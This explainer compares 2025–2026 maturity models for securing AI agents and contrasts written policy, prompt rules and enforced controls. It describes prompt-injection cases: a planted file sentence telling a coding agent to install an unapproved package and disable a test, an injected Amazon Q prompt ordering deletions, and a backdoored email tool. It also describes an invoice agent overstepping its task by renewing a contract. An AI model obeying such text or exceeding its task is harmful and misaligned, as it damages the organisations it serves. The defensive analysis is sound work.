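# Maturity models for securing AI agents in production, and enforcement in code versus written policy

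## AI agents, security controls and maturity levels

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it act on other systems as well as produce text. Companies use agents on live systems to process invoices, draft replies to customers and change software. A maturity model is a scale of ordered levels, each with stated requirements, on which an assessor places an organisation, a deployment or a product. Software engineers have used such scales since the late 1980s and software security specialists since about 2009. Researchers and companies began to publish versions for AI agents in 2025 and 2026. Much of what an organisation can show an assessor consists of rules that a language model may or may not follow, a problem that arose only in part with earlier maturity models.

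### From a request to an effect

An agent differs from a chatbot in having a control loop around its language model. *AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, 2026), a maturity model for single agents, describes a loop in which the agent plans, calls tools, reads and writes memory, acts on its environment and decides when to stop. The language model itself only takes in and returns text. Some of its output is a request, in an agreed format, to use a tool, and ordinary software carries out that request.

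OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for corporate security chiefs, defines the main parts of an agent system. The harness is the software layer that connects the model to its instructions, its context, its tools and a place to run. Tools are the operations the agent can request, such as searching tickets or changing a record. Many agents reach them through the Model Context Protocol, a common interface. Credentials are the keys and tokens that other systems accept as proof of identity or access. The runtime is the running program that does the agent's work, whether on a laptop, on a server or in a container. Isolation depends on the environment in which the agent runs and the controls around it, so a harness alone does not isolate an agent.

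In one of the guide's examples, a developer asks a coding agent to fix a bug in a private code repository. Under the arrangement OpenAI recommends, the system first creates a task, often as a token that ties the developer to the agent's runtime and records the purpose of the work. The harness then sends the model the developer's request, its standing instructions and a list of available tools. The model returns a request to read a file. The harness exchanges the task token for a narrower, short-lived credential, calls the repository and adds the file's text to the model's next input. The loop repeats for each test and edit until the model requests a draft pull request, a proposed change that a person can review. The repository creates the pull request, so the developer's request has now changed a shared system.

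An enforcement point is a point along this path where software can allow or block the requested action. There are several, such as where the system issues the credential, where the harness passes on the tool call, and at the repository itself.

Even without an attacker, an agent with a valid credential can take actions it is not entitled to take. OpenAI gives the example of an invoice agent that detects that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that invoice processing can continue. The vendor and the amount may both be within the permitted limits, but renewal means signing a contract, which nobody asked the agent to do. An employee would recognise the new commitment and refer it to a manager, and a conventional program would stop because the case falls outside its rules. The agent may infer that renewal helps with the invoices and attempt the payment.

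### Prompt injection, least privilege and blast radius

Suppose a file in the coding agent's repository contains a sentence telling the agent to install an unapproved software package and switch off a security test. The harness passes the file to the model as text, just as it passed the developer's request, and the model may treat the sentence as an instruction. This is prompt injection, in which an agent reads text in a document, web page or tool result as an instruction. The person who wrote the sentence needs no password, only a way to get text to the agent.

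Least privilege means giving an agent only the access its current task needs. For the bug fix, the agent needs to read the code, run approved tests and open a draft pull request. Merging or deploying the change is outside the task, so the agent should have no credentials that allow either. OpenAI also limits how long access lasts, ending it when the work is finished.

The blast radius is the harm the agent could still do with the enforced controls in place. OpenAI separates it from the reachable surface, which is all the data, actions and destinations open to the agent, and from the maximum completed effect, which is the most consequential thing the agent can finish before an independent decision intervenes. In the example, repository rules block the unapproved package, and the agent cannot merge. If the injected sentence steers the model, the result is wasted time and perhaps a harmful proposal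 waiting for review. If the same agent had permission to merge and deploy, the same sentence could alter the company's product.

Even the restricted agent has read private code, and it could disclose that code if its runtime can contact any address on the internet. An egress control addresses that risk by limiting the outside destinations to which the agent can send data. OpenAI makes a similar point about an agent that summarises customer cases. Requiring human approval before the agent sends a message restricts that route, but the agent has still read sensitive records, and they might leak in other ways.

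### Three things called policy

An organisation can put a rule that coding agents may not merge their own changes in a handbook, in the agent's prompt or in the repository's settings. People in the field call all of these "policy".

A written policy is a rule stated in a document, such as a handbook, for people to follow. Older maturity models mostly use the word "policy" in this sense. In *CMMI for Development, Version 1.3*, a 2010 model for rating how organisations develop products, a process at the second capability level must have, among other things, a policy that the organisation will perform it, a plan, resources and training. A written policy depends on staff knowing it and managers checking that it is followed, and it can fail unnoticed. *Capability Maturity Model for Software, Version 1.1* (Paulk, Curtis and colleagues, 1993) describes immature organisations that have specified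 a process but do not rigorously follow or enforce it.

The sentence becomes a prompt instruction when someone copies it into the agent's standing instructions. It then reaches the model on every run, unlike the handbook, and may well change what the model does. OpenAI accepts that instructions can improve an agent's judgement, but calls them "a weak defense" on their own. Naik and colleagues likewise rate each safeguard from 0 to 3 and allow at most 1 for a rule that exists only in the prompt. One reason for caution is that the model receives both the rule and the injected sentence in the example above as text.

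The third version is a setting in the repository that refuses any merge requested under the agent's identity. *Guide to ABAC Definition and Considerations*, from the US standards agency NIST, describes the general form of such rules, called attribute-based access control. Software checks attributes of the subject, the object, the requested operation and sometimes the surrounding conditions against rules that define what is allowed. Here the subject is the agent, the object is the main branch of the code and the operation is a merge, so the software refuses the request. The check does not consider what the model concluded about the merge, so the limit holds whatever the model decides. This makes the limit an enforced control, and rules in this machine-readable form are called policy as code.

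Somebody has to translate the written policy into a rule that software can enforce. According to ObjectSecurity, a vendor of access-control software, NIST calls the former "Natural Language Policy" and the latter "Digital Policy". The translation can lose meaning. An employee understands "do not commit the company to new contracts" without further explanation, but a payment system that checks only the vendor and the amount would approve a subscription renewal that breaks this policy. An enforced control reliably applies only what its rule expresses, which may be less than the written policy was meant to cover.

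Some safeguards do not fit neatly into these categories. A second language model that reviews proposed actions and recommends whether to escalate them runs as software, but it only gives advice. OpenAI holds that such advisory checks should never be the only protection against an effect that must not happen automatically. The loose vocabulary also makes questionnaires harder to design. An organisation can truthfully answer yes when asked if it has a policy limiting what its agents can do, whether that policy is only a handbook entry or a repository rule that blocks the merge.

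### Where maturity levels come from

The idea of ordered levels entered software through quality management. Philip Crosby's book *Quality is Free* (1979) described five stages through which companies adopt quality practices. Ron Radice and colleagues at IBM, working under Watts Humphrey, adapted the stages to software, and Humphrey took the idea to the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University in 1986. According to Paulk and colleagues, the institute's intended customer was the US government, which wanted a method for judging the capability of its software contractors. The institute published a short framework and a questionnaire in 1987 and the first full version of the Capability Maturity Model (CMM) in 1991.

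The CMM has five levels. At the first, Initial, success depends on capable individuals. At the Repeatable level, an organisation manages projects well enough to repeat its earlier successes. At the Defined level, it has documented a standard process that all its projects adapt. At the Managed level, it measures its process and the quality of its products, and at the Optimizing level it uses those measurements to keep improving. Paulk and colleagues call this an ordinal scale, meaning that the levels are ordered but the steps between them are not necessarily equal. They estimated that moving from the first level to the second could take several years.

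Their report contains an early complaint that organisations rating themselves by questionnaire too often treated the questionnaire as if it were the model. In the institute's procedure, the answers were only a starting point. A trained team tallied them, visited the site, interviewed staff, read documents and then used professional judgement to decide which goals the organisation had met. The findings could still vary with the projects chosen for examination and with whether "the organisation" meant a whole division or one product line.

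CMMI (Capability Maturity Model Integration) succeeded the CMM, and its 2010 version offers two ways of using levels. The staged form gives an organisation one maturity level from 1 to 5, and each level requires every goal in a fixed set of process areas. Level 2 covers seven areas, including project planning and configuration management, and an organisation that satisfies only six of them stays at level 1. In the continuous form, the organisation chooses which areas to work on and receives a separate capability level, from 0 to 3, for each. The resulting profile shows where the organisation is weak, but organisations that chose different areas are hard to compare. CMMI therefore includes a method for converting a profile into a single maturity level.

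The choice between fixed requirements and scores matters for security because good record-keeping does not make up for an agent that can merge anything. Naik and colleagues therefore combine the two. They set fixed requirements, called gates, where strength elsewhere cannot offset a weakness, and use a score for the rest. An agent must meet a level's gates to reach that level, whatever its score elsewhere.

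Two later models focus on software security rather than software development in general: the Open Worldwide Application Security Project's Software Assurance Maturity Model (OWASP SAMM) and the Building Security In Maturity Model (BSIMM). Both date from around 2008 and 2009. According to OWASP SAMM, both derive from OpenSAMM, which Pravir Chandra created. In OWASP SAMM's *Building Security In Maturity Model (BSIMM) compared to Software Assurance Maturity Model*, SAMM contributor Brian Glas explains how the two have since diverged.

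SAMM is prescriptive. It sets out fifteen security practices, each with three levels and an implicit zero, and recommends how to reach the next level. An organisation picks its own target for each practice and need not aim for level 3 everywhere. BSIMM is descriptive and records what organisations do. Black Duck now runs the model, and the latest edition, the *BSIMM16 Report* (2026), draws on 111 organisations and reports 128 activities observed among them.

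The word "level" therefore means different things in the two models. A level 3 activity in BSIMM is one that researchers rarely observe, which does not make it better or more advanced than a level 1 activity. In SAMM, level 3 means mastery of a practice at scale. This difference matters for a new technology such as agents, because a descriptive model can include a control only after some organisations have adopted it, while a prescriptive model can include one that almost nobody has yet if its designers judge it necessary.

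### Who assesses, and what they rate

NIST distinguishes assessors by their stake in the result. The first party is generally the supplier, the second party is the purchaser or user, and the third party is a body with no interest in dealings between the two. Naik and colleagues apply these terms to an agent's developer, an adopter, and an assessor independent of both. ISO, the international standards body, treats certification as another name for third-party assessment. In a self-assessment, an organisation rates itself without an outside assessor.

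The earlier maturity models also differ in who carries out the assessment. Organisations can use SAMM to assess themselves or hire a consultant to apply it. Security professionals collect BSIMM's data through interviews during assessments (Black Duck, 2026). Licensed partners lead CMMI appraisals, according to ISACA, the professional association that runs the programme. Paulk and colleagues distinguished two uses of the original CMM: an open, collaborative assessment to help an organisation improve, and an audit-like evaluation to help a buyer select a contractor. An organisation has good reason to be candid when it wants to know what to fix, but it has a reason to overstate its level when it will show the result to a customer.

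An assessor's independence is separate from the strength of the evidence. An outsider who reads only the handbook knows less about the merge rule than an in-house engineer who has logged in as the agent and tried to merge. Naik and colleagues therefore record the evidence level, which runs from documentation to independent testing, separately from the rating and the type of assessor.

Assessors of agent security rate an organisation's programme, a deployment or a single release of an agent. SAMM and BSIMM rate the programme, meaning how an organisation handles security across its software, and several of the new models do the same for agents. A deployment is one agent in one setting, with its particular credentials, data and limits. OpenAI's question about blast radius applies to deployments, and the company advises a fresh review whenever a deployment gains new tools, data access or autonomy.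 In Naik and colleagues' scheme, a rating applies to one fixed state of an agent's code and lapses when the developer issues a new release.

These ratings can differ sharply. Two companies might install the same release of a coding agent, but one lets it only open draft pull requests while the other lets it deploy to production. The release gets the same level at both companies, but it could do much more harm at the second. The more careful company may still have a weak programme. Without an inventory of its agents, it would have no way of noticing that another team had given the same agent an administrator's key.

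## Models that rate an organisation's security programme

Four maturity models published between March and August 2026 rate how an organisation secures or governs its AI systems as a whole. Industry bodies wrote two for security teams to use straight away, and the other two come from research papers. All four cover agents, but only the papers focus mainly on them. The models also differ in what an organisation must show to claim a higher level.

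### A questionnaire with an evidence cap

The shortest model is *How mature is your AI security posture?* (2026), an online questionnaire from the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals. The institute expects the 15 questions to take about ten minutes. They are divided equally among three pillars. Protect covers how well the organisation controls and tests its AI systems, Utilize covers its security team's use of AI, and Govern covers policy, oversight and staff training. Someone in the organisation scores each answer from 0 to 5, and the tool converts the scores into one of five stages, from Unaware to Optimizing.

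One question in the Protect pillar is whether agents have "distinct, scoped credentials with documented human owners and least-privilege access". An organisation whose agents use the credentials of staff or other software scores 0 or 1. If some agents have their own credentials, it scores 2. A score of 3 requires a separate identity, limited access and a named owner for every agent. For a 4, the organisation must also rotate and withdraw credentials automatically, and for a 5 it must grant permissions only when an agent needs them. Scores of 3 and above require limits set in software, which a written policy alone cannot provide.

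One question in the Govern pillar covers what happens after an agent causes harm, and whether an audit trail proves "the chain of authority from human authorization to agent action". A score of 3 requires incident procedures written for AI and logs that link the agent's steps and tool calls. For a 4, the organisation must have records of how the agent reached its decisions and track how long it takes to detect and respond to AI incidents, but it does not have to show that those times are short or improving.

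SANS Institute repeats one rule at the head of every pillar. Respondents who can describe what they do, but cannot point to "a document, policy, or metric", should give themselves no more than 2. The rule discourages optimistic guesses, but respondents apply it to themselves, and a written policy is enough to satisfy it. Suppose a company's policy requires every agent to have its own credential. A manager who believes that staff follow the policy could in good faith answer 3, which describes an enforced control, while half the agents share an administrator's key.

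The tool then combines the pillars into an overall stage, adjusting the weight of each pillar to the industry profile the respondent chooses. Most profiles give Protect and Govern more weight than Utilize. The overall stage can be at most one above the Govern stage and at most one above the lowest pillar. Rounding aside, the second limit makes the first redundant, since Govern can never score below the lowest pillar.

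The questionnaire gives no figures for the weights, but suppose they are 40% for Protect, 20% for Utilize and 40% for Govern. An organisation that scores 4, 1 and 4 has a weighted average of 0.4 × 4 + 0.2 × 1 + 0.4 × 4 = 3.4, but its overall stage is 2 because its lowest pillar score is 1. It controls its agents well and has sound oversight, but gets a lower stage because its security team makes little use of AI, which has no bearing on what a hijacked agent could do.

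The caps can also miss a serious weakness, because they apply to pillars and not to single questions. If the tool averages the five answers in a pillar, an organisation that scores 1 for agent credentials and 5 for everything else in Protect would get 4.2 for that pillar, and neither rule would lower it. The institute has not published a trial alongside the tool, such as one comparing the stages that two employees get when they each rate their organisation.

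### Indicators in twelve categories

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, deliberately left the security team's own use of AI out of its *AI Security Maturity Model (AISMM)* (2026). The organisation with scores of 4, 1 and 4 might therefore reach level 4 in much of this model while the other tool places it at Stage 2. The alliance assumes that an organisation already has a conventional security programme and wants to know what AI changes. The model rates that programme and is not meant to establish whether any particular AI project is secure.

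The model has twelve categories in three domains. The Foundational domain covers governance, organisation management, identity and access, and monitoring. The Structural domain covers infrastructure, models, applications, and data. The Procedural domain covers risk and provider assessment, development and supply chain, compliance, and incident response. Several categories address agents. Identity and access includes agents' credentials and chains of delegation, monitoring includes logs of their actions, application security includes restrictions on their tools, and incident response includes plans for a compromised agent.

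Two of the categories separate written policy from enforcement. Governance covers policies, decision rights and registers of approved uses. Organisation Management covers "technical enforcement of governance decisions", such as cloud settings that restrict which AI services staff can use. An organisation that has written a full set of policies but enforced few of them should get a high level in the first category and a low one in the second, a difference that a single overall stage would obscure.

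The five levels are Initial, Repeatable, Defined, Capable and Efficient, and the alliance bases them on the old Capability Maturity Model. Each category has one to three control objectives at each level from 2 upwards, for a total of 48 to 144. Level 1 has none because it is the starting point, where an organisation has no AI-specific capabilities to measure.

The alliance treats the control objectives as indicators, whereas CMMI's goals are requirements. Meeting an objective suggests, but does not prove, that an organisation is at or near a level. The alliance chose objectives that distinguish one level from the next, so some describe practices that nobody would recommend as a final state. For example, reconciling three sources by hand can indicate level 2. Indicators are quicker to check than requirements, but an organisation that knows them can satisfy them and neglect the rest of the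 capability. In a companion document, the alliance explains for each objective why an organisation that meets it probably has the broader capability. Those explanations rest on the judgement of subject experts.

Each objective also has a label showing which deployment types it applies to. An organisation may run a model on its own infrastructure, use one through a cloud provider's managed service, or use AI through a model company's API or features in other software. Organisations that only buy AI as a service can skip the objectives for self-hosted models. The labels describe who runs the model but give little information about what an agent can do.

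For individual deployments, the alliance has a separate catalogue of controls called the AI Controls Matrix and a questionnaire in which suppliers and users declare which of those controls they have in place. Many AISMM objectives cite controls in the matrix by number, so an organisation that wants to reach level 4 in model security can look up the controls it would need.

An organisation using the AISMM rates itself first in an exercise of about 30 minutes, then against the model's objectives. The companion document lists what an assessor should examine for each objective, such as logs, configurations, registry entries and training records. A configuration file is better evidence of an enforced control than a written policy is. The alliance also encourages organisations to replace objectives that do not suit them, provided the substitute represents the same level, which makes the model easier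 to use but the results harder to compare.

The Cloud Security Alliance advises against aiming for Level 5 in every category. It says most organisations should not aim for it even in most categories, because the last step is costly and often reduces risk only slightly.

Reviewers have examined the model's structure more closely than its contents. In *Introducing the AI Security Maturity Model (AISMM)*, Mogull (2026), the alliance's chief analyst, reports that over 600 comments and suggestions on the categories and level definitions led the alliance to add the deployment types and move some category boundaries. Mogull also writes that the control objectives had not yet been publicly reviewed when the model came out in May 2026. The structure comes from the alliance's Cloud Security Maturity Model, which hundreds of organisations have used. Their experience supports the general layout, but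 it cannot show that the new AI objectives identify the right organisations.

### From access to action

Zero Trust is a security principle under which software checks each request for access instead of trusting users or devices because of where they are on the network. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, built a maturity model on this principle, with five pillars (identity, devices, networks, applications and data) and four levels. Mok, Jo and Lee (2026), in *An Action-Centric Zero Trust Maturity Model for Agentic AI Environments*, argue that checking access is not enough for agents. The invoice agent that tried to renew a subscription, for example, already had valid access. Their model, AI-ZTMM, therefore also rates how well an organisation controls what its agents do once they have access.

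AI-ZTMM keeps CISA's pillars and divides them into 41 functions for an organisation to assess. Of these, 32 adapt existing CISA controls. For example, the register of identities must now include agents. Eight of the nine new functions concern agents' actions or the data they use. One requires checking that each tool call fits the task before it is made. Another defends against prompt injection by requiring the organisation to keep untrusted text apart from trusted context until it has verified the text.

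At the lowest level, Traditional, agents use shared service accounts and nobody audits their actions separately. At Initial, agents have their own identifiers and the organisation keeps lists of the main tools they may use. Enforcement is central to the step from Initial to Advanced, where software controls agents' actions according to policy at several points and the organisation limits what agents can delegate to one another. At Optimal, the organisation also detects rogue agents and uses what it learns to improve its controls throughout an agent's life.

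To decide which actions need control, an organisation sorts them into Permitted, Conditional and Prohibited. It rates each action High, Moderate or Low on seven risk factors: how hard it is to reverse, how quickly it affects other systems, the sensitivity of its data, whether anything leaves the organisation, the privileges it needs, how independently the agent acts, and how much it affects. If n(a) is the number of High ratings for an action a, the rule is

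HighRisk(a) ⇔ n(a) ≥ 2 or Esc(a)

where Esc(a) means that an action with a single High rating meets a danger condition that the organisation has defined in advance. A high-risk action is Conditional if controls such as human approval could bring the risk down to an acceptable level, and Prohibited if they could not. An action is also Prohibited, whatever its ratings, if the law, a safety requirement or the organisation's own policy forbids it, or if it lacks a mandatory authorisation. Everything else is Permitted. Mok and colleagues describe the threshold of two as a working rule, which they refined with experts and did not derive from data.

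The worked example is a factory maintenance agent that can close a coolant valve. This action gets four High ratings because it could cause permanent heat damage, takes effect at once, needs no human confirmation and affects equipment further down the line. It is classed as Conditional because human approval beforehand would reduce the risk enough.

The rule is less reassuring for a coding agent that merges its own changes without approval. The agent's independence is rated High, but a developer can usually undo a merge, the agent needs only limited write access, and the change may affect only one service. With one High rating, the merge is Permitted unless the organisation has forbidden such merges or defined them as a danger condition. If the merge also sends the change straight to customers, its speed and reach are rated High too, and the action becomes at least Conditional. The classification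 of borderline actions therefore depends heavily on rules the organisation has already written. Enforcement is a further step, and one of the new functions requires the organisation to block out-of-scope actions before they run.

AI-ZTMM rates each pillar separately and gives no overall score, because Mok and colleagues think that adding up the ratings could hide dangerous combinations. Each organisation assesses itself and decides what evidence to collect. It also defines terms such as "real time" for itself, since a delay that is harmless in an office could be disastrous in an industrial control system. Two organisations could therefore report the same level for quite different practices.

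Eleven security experts reviewed drafts of the model in six monthly meetings between January and June 2026. Five worked for quasi-governmental agencies, five for universities or government-funded institutes, and one for a private company. They reached agreement by discussion, without votes or ratings. Because they helped shape the model, their approval is not an independent test of it.

For a second check, Mok and colleagues used MITRE ATLAS, a public collection of attacks on AI systems. The collection had not been used to design the model. They took the 38 of its 63 cases that involved language models, other generative models or agents, and divided them into 326 stages. They excluded 81 stages in which the attackers were preparing and 34 that only described the consequences. For each of the remaining 211, two coders independently judged whether the CISA model or AI-ZTMM had a function aimed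 directly at the attacker's method.

The CISA model addressed 78 of the 211 stages, partly addressed 7 and did not address 126. The gaps were mostly in prompt injection and agents' use of tools. AI-ZTMM addressed 95 of those 126, and together the two models addressed 178 stages, or 84.4%. The coders agreed on 89.6% of their judgements about the CISA model (Cohen's kappa 0.852) and 84.4% of those about AI-ZTMM (kappa 0.660). Kappa allows for agreement by chance, so the lower value for AI-ZTMM means its newer functions were more open to interpretation. The coders were judging coverage, and no one has yet tested whether two assessors would give the same organisation the same level.

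AI-ZTMM has a criterion for the weakness in each "addressed" case, but the coverage check cannot establish that meeting it would have stopped the attack. In July 2025, for example, an attacker used an access token with excessive permissions to insert a prompt into Amazon Q Developer Extension, a coding assistant with about 960,000 installations. The prompt told the agent to delete local files and cloud resources, and only a syntax error prevented the damage. The CISA model covers the misuse of the token, while AI-ZTMM adds functions for the injected prompt, the agent's freedom to act without approval and the attempted deletion. In another case, an attacker published 15 harmless versions of postmark-mcp, a tool that lets AI assistants send email, and then added one line that secretly copied every message to an outside address. The relevant functions in AI-ZTMM include an egress control.

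### What a simulation can show

*Governing the Agentic Enterprise* (Acharya, 2026) addresses the problem of companies losing track of their agents, which Acharya calls agent sprawl. He lists five forms: agents that duplicate each other's work, shadow agents, orphaned agents, permissions that grow over time, and unmonitored chains of delegation. His Agentic AI Governance Maturity Model (AAGMM) has five levels and twelve governance domains, and builds on NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI.

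Acharya tested the model by simulating organisations at each of the five levels in five business scenarios. He ran 750 simulations, or 30 for each combination of level and scenario if he divided them evenly. Compared with organisations at level 1, those at levels 4 and 5 had 96.4% fewer risk incidents, a 94.3% lower sprawl score and a 32.6% higher rate of effective task completion. The differences between all the levels were statistically significant, with very large effect sizes.

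These figures are weaker evidence than they look, because simulated organisations behave as their programmer specified. Someone has to decide what each level changes, such as the chance that a company notices an unregistered agent or removes an unneeded permission. The simulation then calculates the consequences. This can show whether a set of assumptions is consistent, which assumptions matter most, and how small effects add up across many agents, but it can't establish that real companies at level 4 have fewer incidents, because the benefit of a higher level follows from the assumptions.

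Statistical significance adds little in a simulation, because a researcher can make almost any difference significant by running the simulation more often. A large effect size means only that the levels differ a lot compared with the simulation's random variation. Naik and colleagues therefore list AAGMM as "validated by simulation only". Better evidence would come from following real organisations and counting their incidents. Mok and colleagues acknowledge that their model needs the same test.

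| | SANS Institute | Cloud Security Alliance (AISMM) | Mok and colleagues (AI-ZTMM) | Acharya (AAGMM) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is rated | AI security, including the security team's use of AI | The security programme for AI | Control over agents' access and actions | Governance of agents across a business |
| Dimensions | 3 pillars, 15 questions | 12 categories in 3 domains | 5 pillars, 41 functions | 12 domains |
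| Levels | 5 | 5, with indicators from level 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Enforced control required | Agent credentials, from a score of 3 | Mainly organisation management, identity and application security | Central from Advanced upwards | Not compared |
| Document can suffice | As evidence for any score above 2 | Mainly in governance, for policies and decisions | Possibly anywhere, since the organisation chooses the evidence | Not compared |
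| Testing | No trial published with the tool | Public review of the structure, but not of the objectives at launch | Expert review and a check against 38 attack cases | 750 simulation runs |

### Activity and effect

In *The CASE Framework*, Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026) object that existing maturity models "measure whether governance activities exist and how broadly they are adopted". They are criticising AAGMM, various consultants' frameworks and Microsoft's model for adopting agents. The objection also applies to parts of the SANS Institute questionnaire, where an organisation gets credit for tracking its response times however slow they are.

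Evidence rules partly address this problem. The SANS Institute requires a record to support any score above 2, but that record may be the same written policy whose effect is in doubt. The Cloud Security Alliance goes further by telling assessors to look at configurations and logs. A repository setting that blocks merges by agents, for example, is more than an activity because it enforces a rule. However, neither body has a general requirement for a practical test, such as trying to merge as the agent, to reach a higher level.

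The rest of the objection is about whether an organisation is doing the right things, and better evidence would not settle that. Telukunta and colleagues argue that a single agent, a group of interacting agents, a team of people and agents, and a large automated fleet fail in different ways and need different methods of control. A safeguard that keeps one agent stable may do nothing to stop an error from spreading through two hundred agents. A review board can hold every meeting its charter requires, and have excellent minutes to show an assessor, but still approve more agents than its members can supervise.

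For human oversight, they propose a condition that an organisation can fail:

V(human) × G ≥ V(agents)

V(agents) is the variety of behaviour that people must supervise at the busiest moment, V(human) is the variety that they can handle unaided, and G is the increase they gain from tools that sort, summarise and escalate cases. This addresses the review board's problem directly because it compares the board's workload with its capacity. These quantities are difficult to measure because an organisation would need a common unit for reviewers' capacity and agents' behaviour, and counting alerts or approvals would capture only some of either.

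Telukunta and colleagues also criticise existing models for averaging scores, which lets strength in one area hide weakness in another. They give most of the weight to the weakest of their four layers. This criticism applies less to the newer models, because the SANS Institute tool caps its average and AI-ZTMM has no overall score.

When they used their own maturity model to score 35 deployments from public information, all 35 fell in the lowest band. Practice may be that poor, but companies seldom publish details of their security, and an outsider may score an undisclosed control as missing. If every case falls in the same band, an organisation also can't use the scale to see whether it is doing better than others.

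### How much the frameworks cover

A model can also fall short by leaving out an important threat. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) compared 16 AI security and governance frameworks with a list of threats to systems in which several agents work together. The study predates the SANS, AISMM and AI-ZTMM models and does not rate them, but it gives an idea of the guidance available to the designers of those models.

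The researchers used generative AI to draw up the list. Starting from an 86-chapter technical description of multi-agent systems, they prompted a model to look for threats in each component and explain how each differed from the threats facing a single AI model. This produced about 1,700 candidates, which a specialist with an NVIDIA certification in agentic AI reviewed in a first round. The final list has 193 items in nine categories. One item concerns approval systems that carry out a request if nobody answers in time. An attacker can submit a dangerous action to such a system on a Friday and have it run before anyone returns on Monday.

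Nguyen and colleagues scored all 16 frameworks on every item using a three-point scale, and expected an average of at least 2. OWASP's Agentic Security Initiative scored best overall, with 65.3% coverage. A US Defense Department toolkit for generative AI scored best on the development and operation of agents. The weakest category across the frameworks was non-determinism, agents' tendency to behave differently from one run to the next, which averaged 1.231. Data leakage was the second weakest, at 1.340. Five of the threats had no coverage in any framework.

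They also report that no framework achieved majority coverage of any single category, which is hard to reconcile with an overall score of 65.3%. The percentage may be a share of the available points. If so, it is an average of 1.96 out of 3, just under the minimum that the researchers expected, and does not show that the best framework deals adequately with two-thirds of the threats.

Some items on the list also overlap. At least two concern coding suggestions that run tools without the user's knowledge, so a framework can lose points twice for one omission. A different prompt or reviewer might have produced a different list and perhaps a different ranking.

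For the same reason, the 84.4% that Mok and colleagues found for AI-ZTMM and the CISA model together does not show that the pair is better than the OWASP guidance. Mok and colleagues counted stages of documented attack cases, while Nguyen and colleagues used threats that an AI model had proposed, some of which nobody has yet carried out. Using only documented cases misses attacks that haven't happened yet, while using proposed threats gives a remote possibility the same weight as a common attack.

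## Models that match governance to the kind of agent deployed

A single maturity level for a whole organisation can hide large differences between its agents. A company might have a general AI policy, run an occasional security test and read its logs once a month. That may be adequate for an assistant that a software vendor has built into the company's email program, since the vendor decides what the assistant can do. It is far too weak for an agent that writes and runs code under a developer's cloud account, which could delete a database weeks before anyone read the log. The Cloud Security Alliance rates the security programme, whereas OWASP and Amazon Web Services (AWS) set governance or controls according to the kind of agent.

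### OWASP's tiers and governance levels

The Enterprise Adoption Maturity Model is part of OWASP's *State of Agentic AI Security and Governance 2.01*, first published as version 2.0 on 3 June 2026. Ariel Fogel of Pillar Security, who co-led the report, presented the model at a conference the next day. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe* (2026), Fogel argued that most organisations deploy agents faster than they can govern them, and that their governance still suits the simpler AI assistants that came before.

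An organisation places each agent workflow on two scales. One describes what it has deployed:

| Tier | Name | What puts an agent there |
|---|---|---|
| AT0 | Shadow AI | Staff use it without the organisation's knowledge or approval |
| AT1 | Vendor embedded assistant | The vendor controls it fully, and the organisation only uses it |
| AT2 | Platform integrated | It works with the organisation's data on an AI platform but cannot run arbitrary code |
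| AT3 | Citizen developer agent | Staff set up its steps and prompts without writing code, and it acts on real data |
| AT4 | Code executing agent | It writes and runs code with privileges on a local machine or in the cloud |
| AT5 | Custom in-house agent | The organisation built it and controls its identity, tools and boundaries |

The tiers broadly follow how much an agent can do and how much responsibility the organisation has for it, but they do not rank agents strictly by danger. An in-house agent that only answers questions about holiday entitlement belongs in AT5, above a coding agent in AT4 that could delete a server. AT0 covers agents the organisation does not know about, whatever they can do, so a coding agent that a developer installs without telling anyone belongs there even though it has the same powers as one in AT4.

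Cycode's *5 AI Security Maturity Models Compared (2026)* (2026), a comparison by a security vendor, notes that OWASP treats shadow AI as a tier that an organisation can only eliminate, not govern in place. The company could ban the developer's agent or approve it, and approval would make it an AT4 agent with the controls that tier needs. Cycode reports that OWASP expects the classification to take several quarters, because most organisations lack the tools to inventory their agents. Cycode fears that managers will instead fill in the model from memory before a board meeting. They would then miss any agents they didn't know about.

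Accounts of the model's size differ. Infosecurity Magazine lists the six tiers above and four governance levels, which would make 24 cells, while Cycode describes nine tiers and five levels, or 45 cells. The magazine's list appears to be incomplete. The magazine describes a deployment scale that extends to multi-agent and federated systems and a governance scale that reaches "adaptive automated enforcement", but none of the listed tiers or levels mentions these. The missing tiers would matter most to organisations whose agents work together or delegate tasks to one another.

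The other scale describes governance. At Level 0 ("Unaware and ad hoc"), the organisation does not recognise that agents bring their own risks. It keeps few logs and would treat an agent incident as an ordinary IT problem. At Level 1 ("Experimentation without guardrails"), it runs pilot projects under a generic AI policy, with occasional red-teaming (testers acting as attackers). Nobody has defined how far an agent may act alone or when it must refer a decision to a person, and accountability is vague.

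Level 2 (Policy-defined, human-in-the-loop) adds much of what Level 1 lacks. Formal policies link each use of AI to the regulations that apply to it, such as the EU's data protection law. Governance has a named owner, perhaps a chief AI officer, and a person must approve high-impact decisions. The organisation also keeps logs, tracks versions and maintains an inventory of the components in its AI systems, but it monitors the systems only periodically.

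At Level 3 (Integrated, continuous oversight), the organisation treats its agents as critical infrastructure. Software enforces machine-readable policies throughout a system's life, dashboards show in real time when an agent starts to behave unusually, and staff can pause the agent with a kill switch. The organisation also sorts workflows by risk and grants agents autonomy in steps.

Levels 2 and 3 differ largely in how quickly they catch mistakes. An agent that takes ten actions a minute takes about 100,000 in a week. At Level 2, a person would approve the few that the organisation had classed in advance as high-impact. A weekly check of the logs might find a mistake among the rest, but by then the agent could have repeated it thousands of times. At Level 3, software would check the actions as they happened and could stop the agent after the first few. Fogel made the same argument at the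 launch, saying that agents work at machine speed, so monitoring has to keep up. He also recommended short-lived credentials and cryptographic proof of identity, so that security teams can trace and limit each action.

The description of Level 2 does not specify whether software must enforce the human approval. A company can claim the level if its payment system blocks any payment without a recorded approval, but also if the rule appears only in a handbook or in the agent's prompt.

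Each combination of tier and level has a colour. Green means governance matches the deployment, and yellow means the security and governance teams may lack full oversight. Red means the organisation has deployed an agent without the governance it needs. Fogel advised, "Don't operate in the red cells." An organisation that finds an agent in a red cell can either invest in controls designed for agents or cut the agent's permissions and autonomy until existing controls are enough.

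The simplicity is deliberate. John Sotiropoulos, who co-leads OWASP's work on agents, said at the launch that long, frequently updated guidance puts a "cognitive tax" on busy teams. He wanted them to find their most advanced agents, look at the riskiest work first, and decide whether to add controls or constrain those agents.

### Two agents at a Level 1 company

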